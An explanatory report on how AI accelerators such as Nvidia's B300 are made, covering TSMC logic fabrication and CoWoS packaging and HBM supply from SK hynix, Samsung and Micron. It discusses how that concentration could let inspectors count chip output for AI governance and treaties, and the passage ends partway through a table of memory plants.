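# Semiconductor supply chain concentration: the few firms that make AI accelerators, and how their output could be audited

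## How an AI accelerator is made, and who makes each part

An AI accelerator is a processor package used mainly to train and run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Almost every frontier accelerator needs three things that few firms can supply: logic dies, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it quickly to the logic; and advanced packaging, which joins the two with far denser connections than a circuit board allows. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the logic dies and does the packaging for the leading American designs. Three firms make the memory: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

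Because that list is so short, some AI governance researchers propose counting the world's AI chips at the factories, before anyone sells them. Whether such a count could work depends a good deal on the production steps inside the factories and their order.

This section follows Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, because Nvidia has disclosed its main parts. Nvidia has a newer design, Rubin, which it expected to begin shipping in the second half of the fiscal year that ends in January 2027. Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process for its logic but goes through the same kinds of plant.

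### From design to logic die

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes a "fabless" strategy, in which Nvidia designs the chips and outside suppliers handle wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. At the design stage, Nvidia produces only a set of files. An auditor can't use them to count chips, because the same files can be used to make one chip or a million.

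The design files go to a foundry, a firm that makes other firms' chip designs in plants called fabs. TSMC is the foundry for the B300. Its fabs start with wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and build up the circuits in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch it, and deposit metal or insulator. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The finished wafer holds many copies of the same rectangular circuit, each called a die. TSMC tests the dies and saws the wafer apart. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

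A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, known as the reticle limit. TSMC's *CoWoS* page equates 3.3 reticles with roughly 2,700 square millimetres, so one reticle is a little over 800. Nvidia wanted more silicon than that in a single processor, so it built the B300 from two dies. According to *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, each die is as large as the machine can print, and the link between them carries 10 terabytes a second. The two dies hold 208 billion transistors in total, and software treats them as one GPU. The B300 therefore counts as one accelerator but two logic dies, whereas Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, had one die per GPU.

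TSMC makes these dies on a process it calls 4NP, a refinement of its 5-nanometre node. A node is a manufacturing generation. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with denser circuits, though the numbers stopped matching any measurable length on the chip long ago.

### The memory stacks

While TSMC makes the logic, a different company makes the memory in a different plant. HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, assembled in a different way. The manufacturer stacks DRAM dies on a base die, which connects the stack to other components. Thousands of vertical, copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), connect every layer to the base.

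ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-industry conference, gives SK hynix's own account of the sequence. The company etches the holes and fills them with copper, adds the metal wiring, grinds the wafer thin, processes its back side, and cuts out and stacks the dies. Thinning is delicate because thin dies warp, and a stack with more dies has to fit into the same height as one with fewer. SK hynix then tests each finished stack before it is packaged with a processor.

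A B300 has eight memory stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies on a base die. Each stack holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 288. The chip therefore needs 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies in addition to its two logic dies. A correction note at the foot of Nvidia's post gives the number of stacks as twelve, apparently by confusing stacks with layers. The specifications in the body of the post and Lockwood's technical notes on the chip both give eight. The width of the memory connection confirms this, since Nvidia gives a total of 8,192 bits and each stack contributes 1,024. Dividing a year's supply of stacks by twelve instead of eight would undercount the accelerators by a third.

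Nvidia buys its memory directly from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron rather than through TSMC. The same memory stacks should therefore appear in the memory maker's sales records, Nvidia's purchasing records and the packaging plant's receipts.

### Why the memory sits beside the logic

*The Chronicle of TSMC CoWoS* (Nenni, 2026) attributes the rise of advanced packaging to the fact that data movement, more than raw computation, came to limit what a system could do. The B300, for example, can read from its memory at 8 terabytes a second, so reading all 288 gigabytes takes 36 milliseconds. If a language model's parameters filled the memory and the chip had to read all of them for each step of its output, it could take no more than about 28 steps a second, however fast its logic.

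HBM moves more data per second mainly by using more wires, rather than by sending data faster along each one. According to an SK hynix explainer for general readers, a typical DRAM chip has eight data paths, the memory module that plugs into a PC has 64, and one HBM stack has 1,024. Matching the number of paths on a B300 would take 128 ordinary modules. No circuit board has room to run that many traces to a single processor, and signals on long traces also use more energy. The same number of connections becomes practical over a very short distance with microscopic wires, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the logic, on a surface that can carry such fine wiring.

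### Packaging

TSMC's packaging method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is the order of assembly. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the main CoWoS variant at the time.

TSMC first makes an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries wiring but no transistors. The chips will sit side by side on top of it, connected by its wires. Making an interposer resembles ordinary wafer fabrication. The plant etches holes partway into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and lays several levels of wiring over them.

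The next step is called "chip on wafer". Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the tiny solder bumps that join them to it. Resin fills the gaps and encases the chips. The plant then turns the assembly over and grinds the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper at the bottom of the holes.

In the last step, "on substrate", TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side, cuts the wafer into individual units and mounts each on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that brings in power and carries signals out. The finished object is called the package, and it is what people usually mean by "an AI chip". For very large packages, TSMC recommends variants without the single silicon slab, such as CoWoS-L, which instead sets small silicon bridges into a moulded layer.

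The interposer partly explains why so few firms do this work. Contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor (known as OSATs) have offered comparable processes, but they must buy the interposer or bridge from a foundry, as Patel and colleagues point out. A foundry like TSMC can make either in-house and already has the logic dies.

One defective stack at this stage can spoil two good logic dies and seven good stacks, so manufacturers have a strong commercial incentive to test parts before joining them. An auditor would therefore not have to introduce the practice of counting good and bad units at these plants.

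Logic dies are finished before packaging begins, and they may be held in stock between the two steps. Epoch AI, in the notes to its component data, gives the example of Blackwell chips that Nvidia held as unfinished stock in the third quarter of 2025. Their logic wafers were done, but the chips did not yet have memory or packaging. The two steps can also happen in different countries. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first production Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Fab 21, near Phoenix, Arizona, the dies still had to go to Taiwan to become finished chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. Auditors who counted wafers in Arizona and packages in Taiwan could therefore count the same chips twice, unless they linked the two counts.

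### From package to server

After packaging, contractors mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers, often with eight GPUs each, or into whole racks. Nvidia names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its final products. Its GB300 NVL72 rack holds 36 Grace processors and 72 B300 GPUs. The GPUs contain a total of 144 logic dies and 576 memory stacks.

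Only a few companies have handled the chip up to this point, but it can take many routes from here. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, who sell to cloud providers, AI developers, other businesses, start-ups and governments. Nvidia says that virtually every major server maker offers its platforms. Anyone trying to find out where all the B300s went would have to follow each chain of sales to its end, and a rack can change hands after that.

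### Why count at the source

Some rules work only if somebody knows how much computing power exists and who has it. One example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded later that year. As *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes, the rule would have put most countries in a middle tier and capped the total computing power each company could place in each of them. Such a cap is hard to enforce against chips that nobody has recorded. Proposed treaties to limit AI development face the same problem, with higher stakes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) offers draft text under which monitors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility.

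Counting chips where they run, rather than where they are made, leaves large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews what Epoch AI found using public documents and satellite images. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them, and it identified the buildings that housed about 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, and a government with legal powers would do better, but small sites are hard for anyone to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably not too hard. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100.

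A chip plant, or fab, is large and costly, and it depends on specialised suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips today, because of the size and complexity required. They conclude from the small number of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers that "this concentration makes production monitoring feasible". Scher and colleagues make a similar argument, based on a supply chain they call "narrow and specialized".

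A count at the plants would give the number of chips made, but it would not show who holds them and would miss chips made before it began. Inspectors could check other figures against this total. If the plants made five million accelerators in a year and owners declared four million, inspectors would know that a million were unaccounted for. Today even the size of the gap is uncertain, because the 20.2 million figure is itself an estimate, based partly on Epoch AI's assumptions about company revenue and the mix of products sold.

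The claim is that so few plants make the parts of a frontier accelerator that auditors stationed there could establish how many accelerators the world produces, accurately enough to base a law or treaty on the figure. The number of plants is indeed small, but that alone doesn't show that auditors could produce such an accurate count. TSMC's advanced fabs also make chips for phones and PCs, and Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that inspectors would face. They also assume that the relevant plants are known and covered by the agreement, which is least certain for China.

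## Logic fabrication: TSMC and its few rivals

Outside China, TSMC makes nearly all AI logic dies, so inspectors of the fabs that make them would spend nearly all their time at one company. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, puts TSMC's share of the logic chips in AI data centres at essentially 100 per cent. It lists Nvidia and AMD as customers, and says TSMC also makes the accelerators that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI design with partners. Intel has its own fabs but also buys processors from TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, whose accelerators use dies from the Chinese foundry SMIC.

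### Which node and which fab

The leading designs use two generations of TSMC's process, and Epoch AI lists the node for most of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, includes Nvidia's Rubin among the chips competing for 3 nm wafers, and Amazon describes Trainium3 as its first 3 nm AI chip.

| Designer | 5 nm family | 3 nm family |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell | Rubin |
| Google | TPU v6 | TPU v7 |
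| Amazon | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
| AMD | Instinct MI300 | Instinct MI350 |

Blackwell's 4NP process counts as 5 nm here because TSMC includes its 4 nm variants in the 5 nm generation when it reports revenue, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

Matching a chip to a specific fab is harder. TSMC reports revenue by node and by broad market, such as smartphones or high-performance computing, but not by product or fab, so outsiders can usually tell only which sites run the right node. The table below lists those sites. Most of the dates come from *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 results call.

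| Site | Node | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 5 nm and 3 nm | In production; new 3 nm fabs due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | 2 nm | Output rising |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Output rising |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
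| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and newer | Under construction |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 |

Inspectors would have to keep such a list up to date, because a fab's node can change. On TSMC's Q2 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers and moving work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. According to The Decoder, TSMC also sends some 3 nm wafers to other fabs for certain layers. One wafer may then pass through two fabs, which adds another risk of double counting.

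### How large TSMC's share is

Concentration among foundries is usually measured by revenue. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives the quarterly ranking of the ten largest foundries by TrendForce, a market research firm, for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had sales of $40.2 billion, or 72.5 per cent of the market, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) calls a record. Samsung had 5.9 per cent, SMIC 5.4, UMC of Taiwan 3.9 and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3.2.

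The 72.5 per cent figure understates TSMC's share of AI chips, because it covers every kind of chip that foundries make. UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the newest nodes years ago. They make chips for cars, displays and power supplies, among other things, and neither could make the main die of any accelerator in the table above. In the same quarter, two-thirds of TSMC's wafer revenue came from 5 nm and newer nodes: 33 per cent from the 5 nm family, 30 per cent from 3 nm and 3 per cent from 2 nm.

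Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes this figure to industry analysts, who may have included 7 nm capacity, so it uses a range of 85 to 95 per cent for 5 nm and below.

A rough estimate from the revenue figures falls within Epoch AI's range. Two-thirds of TSMC's $40.2 billion is about $26.5 billion, while Samsung's foundry business sold $3.26 billion of chips of all kinds. Even if all of those Samsung chips had been 5 nm or newer, TSMC would have had 89 per cent of the two companies' combined advanced sales. Samsung also makes older chips, so TSMC's real share should be higher. However, the estimate wrongly counts TSMC's revenue from packaging and other services as wafer revenue, and it leaves out SMIC and the advanced wafers that Intel makes for its own processors. If Samsung charges less per wafer than TSMC, its share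 of output is also larger than its share of sales.

### Why production stays with one firm

The most visible barrier is cost. In July, TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent of it, or at least $42 billion, going to advanced processes. Samsung's whole foundry business would sell about $13 billion of chips in a year at its second-quarter pace. TSMC can also pay for its expansion out of its own earnings. Its operations generated NT$783 billion in cash in the second quarter, of which it spent NT$496 billion on capital investment.

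Money can't be the whole explanation. Samsung's memory business was earning enormous profits in 2026, and Intel had strong backing from the US government. When an analyst raised both points on the July call, Wei replied that having a lot of money was nice but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more.

Manufacturing skill depends partly on volume. A new process starts with many faults, and engineers find them by running wafers, testing the dies and tracing each failure to a machine or a step. A foundry with more orders has more failures to study and can raise its yield faster. Higher yields lower the cost of each working die, which helps attract more orders.

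Defect rates matter more for AI accelerators than for most chips because accelerator dies are so large. In the simplest textbook model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die. The yield is then e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90 per cent, while a die of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of each half of a B300, has a yield of 45 per cent. Halving the defect rate raises the phone chip's yield to 95 per cent and the large die's to 67 per cent. The same number of wafers then gives about 5 per cent more phone chips but about 50 per cent more accelerator dies. Real yields differ from these, partly because designers include spare circuits and sell some dies with faulty sections switched off. Even so, a foundry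 with a slightly higher defect rate than its rivals can have much higher costs per large AI die.

Phone makers also help TSMC through the difficult early period of a new process node. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's commentary on the second quarter, which mentions TSMC's first 2 nm revenue together with Apple's preparations for a new iPhone. The main accelerators were still on 5 nm and 3 nm at that point. Small phone dies tolerate an immature process better, so TSMC can improve a node on them before using it to make large AI dies in quantity. A foundry without a big phone customer would need another product on which to improve its process.

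Even TSMC finds the start of a new node expensive. It expected 2 nm production to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin fell in the third quarter as 2 nm shipments rose, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Profits from older nodes cushioned the fall, but a newcomer has no older advanced node to support the new one. According to SemiWiki, an industry site, TSMC's 3 nm process is nearing the end of its five-year depreciation period. After that, the fabs can keep using the original equipment without further depreciation expense.

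Customers also find it hard to switch foundries. Each foundry has its own design rules, which specify the shapes and spacings its machines can print. Chip designers follow those rules and license ready-made circuit blocks that fit them. To move a chip to another foundry, they have to redo much of the layout, replace the licensed blocks and test everything again. Moving between related TSMC processes is easier. For example, TSMC has designed A13, a node due in 2029, to accept designs made under the rules of A14, due in 2028.

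Wei estimated that a new foundry partnership also takes about five years. The customer has to learn the foundry's process and try it out with test chips, and the foundry has to prepare capacity and increase production. TSMC allows five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the capacity and reach high volume.

Recent sales fit Wei's claim that switching is slow, though he has an obvious interest in making it. In January 2026, TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described TSMC's 3 nm lines as fully booked through 2026 and 2027 and said that some major customers were considering Samsung and Intel. If switching were easy, Samsung should have gained, but its share of foundry revenue fell from 6.5 to 5.9 per cent between the first and second quarters. It is too early to treat this as proof, because a customer that signed with Samsung in early 2026 might not buy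 wafers in volume for years.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

None of TSMC's rivals makes the main logic dies for the accelerators listed above. What these rivals already make in volume is a better test of them than their announcements, which usually come years before large shipments.

Samsung is TSMC's closest rival. It has customers at 4 nm and has a 2 nm process, and 蘇 reports that demand was strong enough for it to raise its prices at 5 nm and below in the second quarter. But its foundry revenue grew by only 1.8 per cent that quarter. Part of its new advanced work was base dies for HBM stacks, which don't do an accelerator's calculations, so inspectors at Samsung could not assume that every advanced wafer for an AI customer held processor dies.

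Samsung can offer logic, memory and packaging together, and it has a site at Taylor, Texas, for customers who want production in the United States. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami*, an industry analysis, describes this as Samsung's main attraction for companies that design their own AI chips. It also finds that Samsung's yields on advanced nodes need to improve and that its packaging capacity for outside customers is far below TSMC's. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, but Creative Strategies regards them as a sign of Samsung's direction and "not yet volume proof". Tom's Hardware similarly judges that Samsung could begin to attract outside customers at 2 nm if its yields stabilise.

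Intel's most advanced process in production is 18A. Its first products are Intel's own processors, Panther Lake for laptops and Clearwater Forest for servers. They show that Intel can make advanced chips, but not that it can make another company's accelerator at scale. Creative Strategies describes Intel's revenue from outside foundry customers as still small and expects Intel to win business first in packaging and from customers that want an American supplier. Intel doesn't appear in TrendForce's table, where the tenth-placed company had quarterly sales of $432 million. 18A's successor, 14A, is still in development.

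Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, has even less output to count. It is building a 2 nm fab in Hokkaido and aims to begin mass production in 2027. It has never produced an earlier node in volume, so its yields will test how far public money can make up for what TSMC learned from decades of orders.

Another possible entrant is Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk's companies. On the October call, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity there. According to the transcript 张 published, the form of any partnership was undecided, but TSMC would have to operate the plant. If the talks succeed, TSMC may run a fab it doesn't own, so rules for inspecting "TSMC's fabs" should cover the plants it operates as well as those it owns.

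An audit would need to include Samsung and Intel despite their small output. If inspectors monitored only TSMC, a buyer who wanted unrecorded chips would have a new reason to use one of the other two. Moving a design to another foundry would take that buyer years, and the parties to an agreement could use that time to bring in new suppliers. But the agreement would have to cover every foundry capable of making an accelerator die, including those with no accelerator customers yet.

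### More sites, the same owner

TSMC's expansion will probably change the list of fabs before its rivals do. By January 2026 TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab, started on the third and was applying for permits for a fourth, according to a company statement quoted by SemiWiki. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its planned investment in the state, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for four or more additional plants, counting both wafer fabs and packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule. By October TSMC was also considering Texas.

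TSMC plans to build 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, so about 70 per cent of its new plants will still be in Taiwan. Cost is one reason not to expand abroad faster. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, rising to three to four points over the next several years.

A TSMC fab in Arizona gives governments an alternative to one in Tainan if an earthquake or blockade disrupts production in Taiwan. But it does little to reduce the world's dependence on TSMC, which controls the process, allocates the capacity and serves the customers at both sites.

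Common ownership would help an audit, because one company could supply comparable records for every site and inspectors would have to learn only one way of working. But they would need permission from Taiwan, the United States and Japan, and an agreement with Taiwan alone would cover a shrinking share of output. They would also rely heavily on TSMC's honesty, because no other foundry would have figures that could expose it if it understated its production. Inspectors would need evidence from other kinds of firm, such as memory makers and equipment suppliers.

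### Who holds the 3 nm and 2 nm capacity

The shortage of advanced logic became severe in 2026. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. By January 2026, Wei was describing a cloud company that saw silicon from TSMC as the bottleneck. Stratechery quotes him as saying that the company had arranged its power supply years earlier.

TSMC's quarterly shipments of 3 nm wafers had already grown by more than 60 per cent during 2025, according to two estimates. Epoch AI divided TSMC's 3 nm revenue by an estimated price per wafer and calculated that shipments rose from about 244,000 in the first quarter to 400,000 in the last. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a rise from 215,000 to 385,000. Demand still exceeded supply in 2026. TrendForce reported that the 5 nm and 3 nm lines were full in the second quarter, and in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm,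 and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both 3 nm and 2 nm were still in short supply.

Nvidia and Apple hold the largest shares of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to Chen's supply chain sources. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, has recently obtained more 3 nm capacity as it prepares more AI chips for production. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides wafers among customers, so figures for individual companies are estimates.

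Phone chips and AI accelerators now compete for the same 3 nm production lines. SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder, expects AI to take 86 per cent of 3 nm output in 2027, up from just under 60 per cent in 2026. Weak phone sales would speed up the shift. SemiAnalysis calculates that if TSMC gave a quarter of its 3 nm phone wafers to AI customers, they would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. A fab's accelerator output can therefore rise sharply without new buildings or equipment, and inspectors who knew only its total capacity would miss the change.

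TSMC began 2 nm production in the last quarter of 2025, but the node did not bring in revenue until the second quarter of 2026, when it made up 3 per cent of wafer revenue. Its share rose to 8 per cent in the third quarter. TSMC expects annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, with demand from both phones and AI. Apple may keep a strong position on the following node, A14, which TSMC is designing from the start for both phones and data-centre chips. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple will take 67 per cent of A14.

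New 3 nm fabs will bring some relief from 2027. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but made an exception for 3 nm because of demand. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip along the way.

When demand exceeds what a foundry can produce, the foundry has little idle capacity for making undeclared chips, which would help an audit. That advantage would disappear in a slump, when fabs have idle machines and more reason to accept an unusual order.

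The shortage also makes customers' orders a poor guide to production, because a company that fears getting too little may ask for more than it needs. Wei joked in July that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks for itself where its chips will go. It has sent teams to look at the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, so that its chips don't end up sitting in a warehouse.

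## High-bandwidth memory: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory stacks for nearly every accelerator that TSMC packages, so an auditor could use their records to check whether TSMC had understated its output. The precision of that check would depend on how many parts each maker loses while making finished stacks, and on how easily its plants can switch between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

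### Building a stack

The memory makers process the DRAM wafers for HBM in their own fabs. Through-silicon vias and extra data connections make an HBM die larger than an ordinary DRAM die of the same capacity, so fewer fit on a wafer. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in the B300, took about three times as many wafers as standard server memory (DDR5) to produce the same number of bits.

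Every later step can ruin a good die. If copper doesn't fill a hole completely, the connection breaks. Grinding can crack the wafer, sawing can chip the edges of a die, and a thinned die can warp so much that some of its solder bumps miss the die below. The makers join the layers in different ways. SK hynix melts all the bumps in a stack at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin, while Samsung and Micron have put a film between the dies and bonded them with heat and pressure. A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper to copper without solder. *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies may adopt it later than expected.

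Makers test the dies before stacking them, but the tests miss some faults and stacking adds new ones. If each layer has the same chance, p, of being free of faults and properly joined, and one bad layer ruins the stack, then a stack of n dies works with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each layer is good | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

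Real stacks have somewhat higher yields than this model predicts, because designers include spare memory cells and spare vias. Makers treat their actual yields as trade secrets. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that its yield on HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, had beaten its plan and it had raised its target, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

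In the table, the same supply of DRAM dies gives 28 per cent more twelve-die stacks at a yield of 99 per cent than at 97 per cent. Inspectors who counted the wafers but relied on the maker's reported yield could therefore miss a lot of memory.

### Why qualification takes so long

After a stack passes the maker's tests, the customer mounts samples beside its own processor and runs them at full speed, at high temperature and for long periods. Some faults appear only after packaging, because signals on more than a thousand data paths have to arrive in sync and the stack sits millimetres from a very hot chip. If fixing a fault requires changing the circuit, the maker has to produce new wafers, which takes months, then build new stacks and repeat the tests.

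In June 2026, TrendForce said that SK hynix had had trouble matching the data signals in HBM4, which had delayed its customer's approval (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). TrendForce expected full-scale production to slip to the third quarter. *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026) dates the first mass-production deliveries to the end of June. Both accounts could be true if those first deliveries were small.

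TrendForce said SK hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM while it waited. A DRAM fab's total capacity is therefore only an upper limit on the HBM it can supply. The actual amount can change within months without new construction.

### What HBM4 changed

HBM4 has 2,048 data paths per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. Samsung's version runs each path at 11.7 gigabits a second, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for HBM3E, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A Samsung stack can therefore move about 3 terabytes a second, up from 1.2 for the fastest HBM3E.

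All data entering or leaving an HBM stack passes through the base die at the bottom. In earlier generations, the memory makers produced this die on their own DRAM processes, whose transistors suit storage better than speed. For HBM4, Samsung and SK hynix switched to logic processes. Samsung uses its own foundry's 4 nm line. SK hynix, which has no advanced foundry, announced in 2024 that it would use TSMC's. Micron kept its first HBM4 base dies in-house but chose TSMC for the next version, HBM4E.

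A long stoppage at TSMC's fabs could therefore hold up SK hynix's stacks as well as Nvidia's logic dies. Samsung is less exposed, since it can make a whole HBM4 stack itself. It told investors in October that its base die had reached the best yield in its foundry's history for such an early stage of production, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

Inspectors could also use TSMC's deliveries of base dies to check how many HBM4 stacks SK hynix builds. Each stack contains exactly one base die, however many DRAM dies sit on top of it, so SK hynix cannot build more stacks than the number of base dies TSMC delivers plus any it already had in stock. Inspectors could compare that limit with SK hynix's production records, and the two companies would have to coordinate to falsify both. The check would be weaker at Samsung, which makes its own base dies and would therefore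 supply both figures.

The same link makes SK hynix a slightly less independent check on TSMC, because SK hynix's records could reveal accelerators that TSMC, its supplier, wanted to hide. Nvidia's direct purchases of memory would still create separate records.

### Who leads, and how quickly the lead moves

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each company's share of HBM revenue by quarter:

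| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

These are estimates, and Counterpoint revises them. In *SK hynix tops DRAM market for three consecutive quarters*, it first put SK hynix's share for the third quarter of 2025 at 58 per cent; it now gives 56. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but Samsung's gain of 18 points in a year is far too large to be the result of a revision.

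HBM4 accounts for part of that gain. Samsung took a risk by building its HBM4 from its newest DRAM generation, 1c, while its rivals began with 1b, the older generation they already used for HBM3E. Samsung raised 1c yields quickly enough to begin commercial shipments in February 2026, months before SK hynix.

However, Samsung must have gained ground in HBM3E too. Its share had already risen by eight points in the third quarter of 2025, before it sold any HBM4 commercially. In the second quarter of 2026, most of the industry's HBM revenue still came from HBM3E. Samsung later said that its HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter, to 60 per cent of its HBM total. If that total grew by a third, as the investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics, HBM4 made up at most 27 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the second quarter. HBM4 would then account for at most about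 nine points of Samsung's 33 per cent share, which had just risen by twelve points.

Prices also affect revenue shares. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that Counterpoint found HBM3E prices had fallen from a year earlier. SK hynix had a larger HBM3E business than Samsung, so a fall in price would have reduced its revenue more, even if it shipped as many stacks as before. Samsung's early start with the more expensive HBM4 probably raised its share of revenue by more than its share of stacks.

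The gap seems to have narrowed further in the third quarter. In July, Samsung said its HBM share could approach its share of the whole DRAM market in the second half of the year, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). In October, it said it believed it had already reached that level. TrendForce put Samsung's DRAM share for the quarter at 37.8 per cent, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). This would put Samsung's HBM share at about 38 per cent, though that figure relies on the company's own assessment.

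SK hynix could recover some of the loss. It expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). It also argues that rivals can't quickly copy its record on yield, quality and customer trust. Forecasters mostly expect a close race. UBS projects that Samsung will ship 41 per cent of HBM bits in 2027 and SK hynix 39 per cent, and Counterpoint also expects Samsung to lead that year (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

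No fourth company entered the HBM table while the lead was shifting, not even CXMT of China, which had 10 per cent of all DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Three smaller Taiwanese DRAM makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, concentrate on older processes. A new entrant would need a modern DRAM process, a stacking line with good yields and a customer willing to spend months testing its samples.

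An audit would therefore have to cover all three companies fully from the start. If inspectors had divided their time by market share in mid-2025, they would have spent less than a sixth of it at Samsung, which earned a third of the revenue a year later.

### The plants

SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, and together they earned 83 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Korean export statistics partly show where in the country this production takes place. As 권 explains, Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The rest of this list comes mainly from company announcements.

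| Company | Site | Work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Icheon, South Korea | DRAM wafers and stacking | In production |
| SK hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | DRAM wafers and stacking | In production; output at the new M15X fab rising |
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea | DRAM wafers | Under construction |
| SK hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana, United States | Stacking | Under construction |
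| Samsung | Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, South Korea | DRAM wafers | In production |
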